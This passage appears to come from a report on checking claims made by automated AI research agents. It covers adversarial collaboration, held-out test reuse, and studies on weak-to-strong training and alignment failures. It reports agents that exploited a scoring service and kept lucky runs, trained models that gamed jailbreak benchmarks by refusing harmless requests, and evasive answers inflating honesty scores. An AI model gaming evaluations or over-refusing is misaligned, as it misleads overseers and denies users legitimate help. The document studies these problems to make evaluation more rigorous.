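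People are not fully independent of the models either. The original authors told Kirgis and colleagues that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval leaves in the errors that people miss, so the overlap may be worst for the errors that most need an independent check. A human who has read the same literature and uses the same benchmarks as the automated researcher may also accept its definition of honesty.

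It makes sense to have models from other families specify the tests for routine claims and to keep human time for decisions that affect many experiments. If a person spends a day deciding what an honesty benchmark should count, and reading replies to check that it does, every later experiment that uses the benchmark improves, whereas a day spent designing a test for one training method improves only one result. People should also specify the tests for the few claims that a decision to release a model depends on, preferably people who have worked on the question but have not seen the automated researcher's answer.

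## Adversarial collaboration between advocates of rival hypotheses

In an adversarial collaboration, advocates of rival hypotheses design the experiment together. Unlike an outside specifier, each has a stake in whether the researcher's claim survives, and so has a reason to look for flaws that the other would rather not find. Because both helped to design the test, neither can easily dismiss it.

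### The procedure

In the honesty example, the steps might look like this:

1. Each advocate states its hypothesis. One says that the training made the model more honest, the other that it made the model more evasive.
2. They look for a measurement on which their predictions differ. Both expect the honesty score to rise, so the score can't settle anything. They disagree about the number of honest answers.
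3. They design the experiment together. They decide to give both versions of the model 100 prompts and sort the replies into honest answers, evasions and lies.
4. They agree in writing what each outcome would mean, and the laboratory freezes the agreement as it would any preregistration.
5. A neutral party runs the experiment and analyses the data.
6. Each advocate writes its own reading of the result, and the laboratory publishes both alongside the neutral party's.

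The written agreement could be as short as this:

| Change after training | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Honest answers rise by at least 10, evasions do not | The model became more honest |
| Evasions rise by at least 10, honest answers do not | The model became more evasive |
| Both rise by at least 10 | Each advocate is partly right |
| Neither rises by at least 10 | Neither hypothesis explains the higher score |

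If the counts match those in the original example, honest answers stay at 45 and evasions rise from 15 to 40, so the evasion advocate is right. The last row is easy to forget because neither advocate gains from it.

*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) traces the method to a 1988 study by Latham, Erez and Locke. Two teams had obtained very different results on whether people should take part in setting their own goals, and they designed new experiments together to find out why. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later championed the approach as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, and took part in several such collaborations.

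### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest example among human researchers, a collaboration known as COGITATE. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its advocates locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is especially important. The mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so the collaboration tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity would occur.

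Planning began in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025). Leading advocates of both theories co-wrote *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which published the predictions two years before the results. Neutral teams did the research, recording brain activity in 256 people: 120 in a functional MRI scanner, 102 by magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients through electrodes inside the skull.

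The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, in three orientations, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images were easy to see, so advocates could not blame a failed prediction on faint images. For the MRI and MEG data, the teams refined their analysis on a third of the participants and reported results from the rest.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
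|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back, and adding the front does not help | The prefrontal cortex too | Both areas revealed whether the image was a face or an object. The back revealed its orientation, but the front mostly did not. Adding the front did not help. |
| How does the brain maintain an image? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | A brief burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. None of the 655 at the front showed the predicted pair of bursts. |
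| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Specialised visual areas and the front, briefly | The preregistered measure supported neither theory. |

IIT passed the duration test by the agreed criteria, although information about orientation faded after half a second. Its most direct failure was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. That evidence is somewhat weak, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the prediction. GNWT's most serious failure was the missing second burst of activity at the front of the brain when images disappeared. This is harder to explain away, because the front responded strongly when the same images appeared, and the researchers found responses to their disappearance elsewhere in the brain. However, an exploratory measure of synchronisation fitted GNWT better than IIT.

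The results did not end the dispute. In a supplement to the paper, IIT's advocates wrote that the findings corroborated their overall claim, since the back of the brain appeared sufficient for consciousness, but acknowledged that the third prediction had failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that GNWT's advocates also published their own reading. The neutral researchers declined to give a verdict. The New York Times reported that the project had run into the same kind of conflict it was meant to avoid.

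Part of the trouble was deciding how much weight each prediction should have. IIT's advocates counted the first one as a success, although the group had agreed beforehand that it was not critical for IIT. The collaboration had ranked the predictions by importance but had no formula for combining them, and Ferrante and colleagues call for one. They also concede that theorists can respond to bad results by changing which part of the brain their theory applies to while keeping its mathematical core. A laboratory should therefore have the advocates write down how much each outcome would change their confidence and which part of the hypothesis they would give up.

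The experiment found evidence against both global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. It could do this because each prediction had its own criteria for passing and failing. If the group had asked only which theory fitted better, it could have named a winner and missed the failures of both. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of the two theories in nonhuman primates and mice.

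### Choosing the experiment by expected information gain

Human advocates usually find a good experiment by discussion. A laboratory with hundreds of possible experiments can rank them by expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment's result would reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. For an experiment that either succeeds or fails, the uncertainty about the result, in bits, is

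H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of success. The expected information gain is then

gain = H(average p across the theories) − average of H(p) for each theory

with both averages weighted by how probable each theory is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the part that would remain even if someone knew which theory was true, such as noise.

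Suppose two advocates disagree about whether the model became more honest, and the two possibilities are equally likely. They could rerun the honesty benchmark, which has a success rate of 0.9 if the model is more honest and 0.8 if it isn't. Or they could have people read a sample of the replies and count the honest answers, with assumed success rates of 0.9 and 0.2 in the same two cases.

| | Rerun the benchmark | Count honest answers |
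|---|---|---|
| Success rate if more honest | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success rate if not | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| H(average success rate) | H(0.85) = 0.610 | H(0.55) = 0.993 |
| Average of the two H values | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Expected information gain | 0.014 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Probability of "more honest" after a success | 53% | 82% |
| Probability of "more honest" after a failure | 33% | 11% |

A gain of one bit would settle the question. Counting honest answers yields about 28 times as much information as rerunning the benchmark. Under the earlier assumptions about repeated runs, even endless reruns would yield only about 0.07 bits. If the experiments differ in cost, the laboratory can divide each gain by the experiment's cost.

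The ranking is reliable only if the success rates are accurate. A researcher that has not thought of evasion would put the benchmark's rates at 0.9 and 0.1 and calculate a gain of 0.53 bits, when the actual gain is 0.014 bits. Each advocate should therefore supply the success rate for its own hypothesis, since an advocate of the evasion hypothesis would immediately predict that the benchmark score will rise.

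### Automated Adversarial Collaboration

Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, automate the whole procedure for psychology. Their system works in cycles:

1. A language-model agent represents each theory. A program called GeCCo, running on Claude Sonnet 4, writes one or more computer models that put the theory into practice.
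2. The system calculates where the models' predictions diverge.
3. The agents propose experiments based on those differences, and the system discards any that are not valid designs.
4. The system selects the experiment with the highest expected information gain.
5. It records the predictions, runs the experiment and updates the probability of each theory.
6. The agents interpret the result, criticise one another's theories and may revise their own before the next cycle.

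The team tested it on three theories of how people sort things into categories. In the Generalized Context Model (GCM), people compare a new item with examples they remember. In RULEX, they use a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. In SUSTAIN, they group similar items into clusters and add a cluster when an item surprises them. One of these theories generated the data in each simulation, and the system had to work out which. The team added noise by replacing up to 40% of the simulated answers with random ones.

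Without noise, the system identified all three theories every time. With noise, it still identified GCM at every level and SUSTAIN reliably at all but the highest. But once more than 10% of the answers were random, it could no longer identify RULEX and ranked a false theory above it.

Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo is better at writing GCM and SUSTAIN models than RULEX models. If so, a true hypothesis can lose because its advocate received a poor model of it. In alignment research, the evasion advocate could similarly lose if the laboratory's classifier for evasive replies were worse than its classifier for lies. A laboratory can test for this problem by simulating data from each hypothesis in turn and checking whether the procedure picks that hypothesis.

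In these simulations, one advocate apparently always held the true theory, so the results do not show what the system would do if every advocate were wrong. The simulations also used no human participants.

### AutoCog

Two months later, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, presented AutoCog, which can replace the theories it starts with. They applied it to a task in which people choose the better of two products from several experts' ratings, knowing how reliable each expert is. Psychologists have three standard theories of how people do this:

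- **Take-the-best:** follow the most reliable expert who rates the products differently.
- **Tallying:** count how many experts favour each product.
- **Weighted-additive:** add up the ratings, giving reliable experts more weight.

AutoCog starts with two theories, each consisting of a description and a program that makes choices. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Each advocate designs an experiment that its own theory should win, and a metric to show the difference.
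2. The system simulates both theories on the experiment. It accepts the design if the metric would separate them at p < 0.01 with 25 participants. If no attempt passes, it uses the last one anyway.
3. It runs both advocates' experiments.
4. It calculates what each theory predicts for every experiment so far. An arbitrator agent compares these predictions with the data and decides which theory to revise or replace.
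5. Another agent writes up to ten candidate replacements, and the system keeps the one that best fits all the data.

The advocates in AutoCog do not design the experiments together or agree on what the outcomes would mean. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acts as both advocates, the arbitrator and the reviser, so there is no independent neutral party. But AutoCog does write a new theory when both existing ones fit badly, which human collaborations rarely manage.

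The simulations tested this, because the strategy that generated the data was never one of the two starting theories. Jagadish and colleagues measured a theory's error as the average squared difference between its choice rates and the true strategy's on 24 pairs of products. When the true strategy was the third standard theory, the average error was 0.066 for the starting theories and 0.013 for AutoCog's final theories. The better theory in each final pair had an average error of 0.0025, which the team could not distinguish statistically from the true strategy.

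They then replaced half of the simulated answers with coin tosses, which barely changed the error (0.011). Replacing three-quarters raised it to 0.029. An AI judge also rated how closely the final theories matched the true decision rule, on a scale where 1 means the same rule and 0.5 a recognisable variant. The average rating fell from 0.70 without noise to 0.60 with half the answers replaced and 0.53 with three-quarters replaced.

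Language models have read about all three standard theories, however, so AutoCog may only have had to remember the missing one. The team therefore tried six strategies that a psychologist would be less likely to propose:

| True strategy | Error of AutoCog's theories |
|---|---|
| Alternate between the two answers | 0.003 |
| Repeat the previous answer | 0.005 |
| Choose at random | 0.014 |
| Consult the experts from least to most reliable | 0.065 |
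| Follow only the least reliable expert | 0.141 |
| Choose against the majority of the three standard theories | 0.214 |

For the first four, AutoCog found the exact rule in at least two of three runs. The errors for the last two are large, given that a theory that predicted a coin toss for every pair could not have an error above 0.25. Jagadish and colleagues say that AutoCog can find theories that behave like these two strategies if it runs for 20 cycles instead of five, but it is unclear whether the listed errors come from the longer runs.

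The team also tested which parts of the system mattered, running each variant three times on each of three true strategies. When random experiments replaced the advocates' designs, AutoCog still recovered take-the-best every time. But it never recovered the other two strategies, repeating the previous answer and starting with the least reliable expert, which the full system had recovered in three of three runs and two of three runs, respectively. This is some evidence that discriminating experiments help a system find less familiar theories.

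There is less evidence that the advocates need to be adversaries. When a single neutral agent replaced them, its designs separated the theories about as well. Recovery was the same for two of the three strategies. For the third, repeating the previous answer, the adversarial version succeeded in all three runs and the neutral one in none, but with so few runs this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1 on an exact test). A laboratory that finds two advocates cumbersome could reasonably start with one neutral designer.

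In another comparison, the team replaced the advocates' metrics with a fixed measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of consecutive answers. This divergence equals the expected information gain for two equally likely theories. The system still recovered take-the-best but not the other two strategies. Jagadish and colleagues point out that fixing the measure determines in advance which differences in behaviour can count as evidence. The honesty example has the same problem. If the only recorded outcome is the honesty score, no calculation of information gain will reveal the value of counting honest answers.

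### AutoCog with human participants

AutoCog also ran twice with people recruited online, 250 in each run. Paying each participant $0.80 came to about $200 per run. In the first run, where experts gave only positive or negative ratings, the winning theory was that people distort the experts' stated reliability by raising it to some power. This theory includes the three standard ones as special cases, since a power near 0 gives tallying, 1 gives weighted-additive and a large power gives take-the-best. On data from an older study, its error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the best standard theory.

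The second run used numerical ratings. AutoCog discarded both starting theories within two cycles and by the end had reduced its error from 0.138 to 0.018. Its leading theory was that extra points matter less when a rating is already high. The researchers preregistered three predictions from this theory and tested them on 150 new people. The theory matched participants' choices more often than any of the standard theories did. Participants preferred a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale to an equal advantage at the high end 58% of the time, whereas simple addition predicts 50%. The remaining prediction passed only narrowly, with an effect of 2.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 6.1.

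These results show that an automated system can abandon two inadequate theories and find a better one, but not that it can find an unfamiliar one. As Jagadish and colleagues note, the idea that extra points matter less at higher levels resembles a central part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's well-known account of how people weigh gains and losses. The finding was new for this task, but a model trained on a lot of psychology would be likely to try it.

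### When neither advocate is right

Two advocates running on the same model may argue sincerely and still choose their theories from the same limited set. Suppose neither considers evasion. One argues that training made the tested model more honest, and the other argues that it learned to recognise the benchmark and behaves as badly as before everywhere else. They agree to apply pressure in ordinary-looking conversations and use the usual scoring program. The success rate is 0.9 if the model is more honest and 0.2 if it only recognises the benchmark, so the expected information gain is 0.40 bits.

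The evasive model also passes this test, which raises the probability of greater honesty from 50% to 82%. The test distinguished well between the two hypotheses and eliminated the worse one. But the calculation assumes that one of the two is true, so evidence against one counts as evidence for the other.

Choosing experiments by expected information gain can even lead the advocates to skip the one they need. Both would predict more honest answers on the original benchmark, say with probability 0.9. Because they agree, counting those answers has an expected gain of zero, although the actual count, unchanged at 45, would be evidence against both hypotheses.

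A simple correction is to reserve some probability for "neither". If the laboratory gives each advocate's hypothesis 40% and reserves 20% for an unknown alternative with a success rate of 0.5, counting the honest answers has a gain of 0.10 bits. The conversation test still has a larger gain, 0.32 bits, but the replies to the original benchmark are already on file, so counting them takes almost no work and should come first. The 20% is a guess, meant mainly to keep such experiments on the list.

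The laboratory should also judge each hypothesis by its own pass mark, as COGITATE did, and not only by whether it fits better than its rival. If neither advocate predicted the result, someone has to look for a third hypothesis. AutoCog shows that a model can sometimes supply one, at least when the truth is familiar or simple. It had trouble with the two strangest strategies, which suggests that the model is least helpful when the truth is something it would not normally propose.

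Using a different model family for one advocate may widen the set of hypotheses, though strong models from different families also tend to make the same mistakes. For an important claim, having a person argue one side is better. None of these studies compared advocates from one model with advocates from two, or with human advocates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Disputes that no experiment can settle

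In the honesty example, the two sides also disagree about whether an honesty score should give credit for evasive replies. One side can say that declining to answer is not lying, and the other that a model which never answers is not honest. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides may agree about every reply and still disagree about the score.

McQueen and Müller offer a template for such cases, based on two projects in which they took turns criticising each other's theories. One person is the advocate of a theory and the other its critic. With the scoring rule as the theory, the steps would be:

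1. The advocate and the critic identify the points in dispute and agree what kind of argument would change their minds. They might agree that the rule needs revision if a useless model can get a perfect score.
2. The critic writes the strongest possible defence of the rule, and the advocate checks it. The critic might write that the rule isolates outright falsehoods, which are the most harmful replies.
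3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they do not rest on a misunderstanding. One objection is that training against the score will teach the model to evade.
4. The advocate replies using only what the rule's defenders have already said, for example that users of the benchmark should report evasions separately. The third and fourth steps repeat as often as necessary.
5. The process ends when the critic concedes that a new argument has saved the rule as it stands, or the advocate concedes that the rule needs revision.

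A neutral mediator can help. In one project, McQueen defended a theory that links consciousness to the collapse of quantum states, and Müller questioned whether it could remain testable. With the physicist Ian Durham as mediator, they worked through a very small example and found that the theory's equations needed many more terms than they had expected.

The template only partly suits a laboratory. McQueen and Müller want publishable progress, so they don't count it as a success if the advocate answers every objection with familiar arguments, but a laboratory would be glad to learn that its definition had survived. They also developed the template from their own work as philosophers and physicists, and nobody has shown that it works with AI agents.

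The main difficulty with agents is interpreting their concessions. A scholar who publicly admits that a theory needs revision gives up something of value, which makes the admission informative. A language model may concede because the other side pressed it, or hold out because it was prompted to. If agents argue both sides, a person should read the strongest defence and the best objection and then decide what will count toward the score.

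## Test tasks the researcher never sees

A held-out task, which the researcher never sees, can expose a mistake that nobody has thought of, whereas the checks described so far depend on somebody thinking of a way the researcher could be wrong. A method that exploits a peculiarity of one benchmark will often do badly on another that lacks it. In the honesty example, the laboratory might reserve a set of conversations in which people need a direct answer, and count how many the model answers truthfully. The evasive model would do no better on these than it did before training, which would reveal the problem even if nobody had considered evasion.

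The laboratory has to decide who builds the test task, how much it differs from the tasks used in the research, how to keep the researcher from seeing it, and how often anyone may test against it.

### Building and isolating the task

Someone other than the automated researcher should build or choose the test task. For example, a researcher that takes honesty to mean the absence of lies will write a test that checks only for lies.

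The builder then has to choose how far to move from the original benchmark:

| What changes | Example for the honesty claim | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100 new prompts from the same source | The gain was luck, or the model memorised prompts |
| Dataset | Another team's benchmark for honesty under pressure | The method depends on the first benchmark's wording or format |
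| Domain | Pressure during legal advice instead of trivia questions | The model became honest only about some subjects |
| Model size | The same training on a model four times larger | The method depends on a weakness of small models |
| Setting | Conversations with real users | The laboratory's tests left out something that matters in practice |

A failure is harder to interpret the more the test task differs from the tasks the researcher worked on. If the training works on trivia but not on legal advice, the researcher may still have been right about trivia. The test task should therefore match the breadth of the claim. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on, but with different material. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, so training that reduces one may not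 reduce the other.

Only the evaluation program could read the held-out data, which was stored under a separate user account. The agents submitted trained models and received total scores without seeing individual questions. This protects the files, but most of the held-out benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web. An agent working on jailbreaks may well have read about the benchmark that would later test it. A monitor had to reject any method that used data from the held-out benchmarks. A newly written, unpublished task avoids this problem but takes more work.

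Feedback can leak answers too. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which two coding agents worked on recordings of Quran recitation. The experimenters fixed a split of 151 recordings for the agents to work on and 107 for the final test, and scored the final solutions themselves. They also stopped the error reports from printing the expected answers, which had been a possible leak in an earlier round. They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorising the other recordings would not help. Telling the researcher this does little harm if it can't access the test recordings, and may discourage it from memorising.

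### How reuse turns a test into training data

A held-out task loses some of its value each time somebody acts on a score from it, most simply by picking the highest score.

Suppose a researcher has 150 methods, each with a true score of 60%, and the laboratory scores each one independently on 200 yes-or-no items. The standard error of a score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The largest of 150 independent errors averages about 2.65 standard errors, so the top-scoring method will score about 69% on average, 9 points above its true score. On 200 fresh items, it would average 60%. With ten methods the inflation would be about 5 points, and with a thousand about 11.

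The figures in the example resemble those of Chen and colleagues, who scored roughly 150 methods per run, with around 200 test examples per benchmark. The inflation in their study is probably smaller than in the example, because their methods differed in quality and all faced the same questions, so some of their errors were shared. If half the variance of the errors is common to all methods, the inflation in the example falls from 9 points to about 6.5. Their scores also combine several benchmarks, which averages out some of the noise.

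Reusing a test set does more harm when the researcher builds its next method from earlier test results. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst picked the attributes most correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% accuracy on the held-out set.

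The best of 10,000 random classifiers would have scored only about 52% on a test of that size. The analyst did much better because each check revealed whether an attribute happened to match the labels in the held-out data, and the classifier combined hundreds of these slight chance matches. An automated researcher can do the same unintentionally by keeping each change to its method that raises the held-out score.

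*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by the same team, gives a way to limit the damage by counting the bits of feedback the researcher receives. If the laboratory answers only "pass" or "fail", k answers can form at most 2^k patterns, so the researcher can end up with at most 2^k different final methods. The probability that its final method is badly overrated is at most 2^k times the probability for a method fixed in advance.

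For a method fixed in advance, the chance of scoring 15 percentage points above its true level on 200 items is at most e⁻⁹, or about 0.012%. If the researcher chooses the method after seeing five pass-or-fail results on the same items, this limit rises to 0.4%. After ten results it is 13%, and after thirteen it exceeds 100% and is useless. An exact score on 200 items has 201 possible values, so one score can carry as much information as seven or eight pass-or-fail results. These are worst cases, and most researchers won't extract all the available information, but they are a good reason to report "pass" or "fail" instead of a score.

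### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also devised a program, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult a held-out set many times. It stands between the analyst and the data:

1. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy. The program calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the result holds up.
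3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that hides whether any one person's record is in a database. Here it hides the peculiarities of individual test items, so the analyst can't tailor a method to them. In the simulation with random labels, a threshold of 4 points prevented the false gain. In another simulation, where 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

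The number of permitted questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method for confirming hypotheses. It suggests that scientists explore with tools like those of Dwork and colleagues, then use the new method before publishing.

An alignment laboratory would have trouble getting the full guarantee, for two reasons. First, answering m questions with an accuracy of τ and a failure probability of β requires a held-out set of at least some constant times ln(m/β)/τ² items. With 150 questions, an accuracy of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%, that is about 3,200 times the constant, even if the budget allows only one overfitted result. Second, the guarantee requires independent examples from one distribution. A held-out benchmark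 from another domain will usually give a different score whether or not the method overfits, and these differences would quickly use up the budget.

A laboratory can get much of the benefit more simply by keeping three sets of tasks. The researcher hill-climbs on the first, somebody uses the second to choose among the leading methods, and nobody looks at the third until the choice is final. *AIRA_2* (2026) says that using one validation set for both hill-climbing and final selection is a cause of overfitting in AI research agents, and that the problem grows as the search gets longer. If a method fails on the third set and the researcher then tries to improve it, the laboratory needs a new third set.

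*FML-bench* (2026) measures overfitting as a method's improvement on the validation data minus its improvement on the test data. A positive gap means the agent overfitted, while a negative one means the test data are harder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap stays small in ordinary machine learning research, even though people reuse validation sets there too.

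### The weak-to-strong study

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had agents work on a small version of this problem, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents look for a way to train the student so that it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The measure of success is performance gap recovered:

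PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, and a new method brings the student to 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a task in which the student judges which of two chat replies is better. Each copy started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. After five days, which included 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods for the same task and reached 0.23.

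The two results came from different conditions. The people adapted existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made their test set essentially a validation set. Some agents kept lucky runs or exploited the scoring service, and the team disqualified the cheating it detected. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and continued the same behaviour.

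The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. Mathematics and code provide better evidence because the team had kept them out of the search, so luck on the chat data could not have produced the gains there. On both tasks, the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The team could adjust settings for each task but not change the method. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still twice the human baseline.

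The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much poorer for code. The chat test alone would not have revealed this dependence, because the student's initial judgements on chat were good enough.

The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had a PGR of 0.78 on chat, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested in production. The method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is, partly from the student's own preferences, and corrects the labels accordingly. On the production data, those preferences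 were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model. One unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence about production use in general, but it shows that a high score on a small model doesn't guarantee an improvement in production.

### Shortcuts that survive a change of data

Wen and colleagues had expected a different safeguard to catch tricks that worked only on particular data. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that was out of distribution, meaning from a different source or level of difficulty. For mathematics, the training problems came from a collection called DAPO-Math-17K and the out-of-distribution problems from AIME, an American competition. For code, the out-of-distribution problems were harder ones from the same collection as the training problems.

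The agents found shortcuts that passed both tests. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so the student could judge solutions by counting answers and ignore the teacher. In code, an agent worked out which solutions probably came from the same language model, which was useful because some models were right more often than others.

Moving to competition problems changes the mathematics, but the most common answer can still be the right one. Moving to harder programming problems does not remove the differences between the models that wrote the solutions. An out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut only if it changes what the shortcut relies on, and these tests did not. A laboratory that has not noticed the shortcut does not know what to change in the test.

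This is why the team hill-climbed on chat, where it had found fewer shortcuts, and saved the other two tasks for checking the methods it found. For example, a trick that depends on how often an answer appears doesn't help in choosing between two chat replies. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents use several domains and datasets during the search and that labs then test the results on new ones.

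### Ten alignment failures

An August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues followed much of this advice. Its first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which existing benchmarks can measure.

The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each one, the agents trained a small open-weight model, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and hill-climbed on three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. A further benchmark stayed hidden. Here are five of the ten pairings:

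| Failure | Benchmarks the agents worked on | Held-out benchmark | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | New reasons to deceive |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | New kinds of jailbreak, different grading |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | The model acts as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | New scenarios |
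| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | GDPR part of PrivaCI-Bench | A different regulation |

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the training closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%.

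Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On the held-out benchmarks, the top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If training had no effect on these benchmarks and each comparison were a fair coin toss, all ten would win about once in a thousand tries. The gains also remained when the team applied selected methods to other models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

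Chen and colleagues then audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and another rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10 (most severe). The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Since the first model makes up the scenarios, a method can't succeed by teaching the trained model a benchmark's format.

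The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the trained model did worse than the untrained one on the second.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Each of three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. But when each team's winning method was tested on three benchmarks the team had not seen, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

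These experiments also had a problem closely related to evasion, which is that a model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. The team checked for this separately. On HarmBench, the methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

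### When the held-out benchmark helps choose the winner

Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose which method to audit with Petri and try on larger models. They took the leading methods on each leaderboard, apparently the top three, and picked the one with the highest held-out score. As they point out, this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice.

This selection has a limited effect. On 200 items, the best of three equally good methods looks about 3 points better than it is, compared with 9 points for the best of 150. The finding that the top method beat the untrained model ten times out of ten does not involve this selection. The selection does affect the chosen methods' held-out scores, and possibly their scores on the larger models, which were tested on the same held-out benchmarks. Petri is cleaner evidence because nobody used it to choose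 a method in the main study.

Petri also gave a less flattering picture of the search. For two failures, the team audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
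| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from getting to the middle of the leaderboard. Moving from the middle to the top made no measurable difference on deception and little on prompt injection. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models may be unable to get much safer, or that progress continues too slowly to detect with four methods. Luck could also contribute, since picking the highest of 150 noisy scores can select a method that is no better than those ranked near it. A laboratory shouldn't assume that the last 20 points on a leaderboard make a model safer.

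The worst deception method had a slightly positive score on the benchmarks but did significantly worse than no training in the audit.

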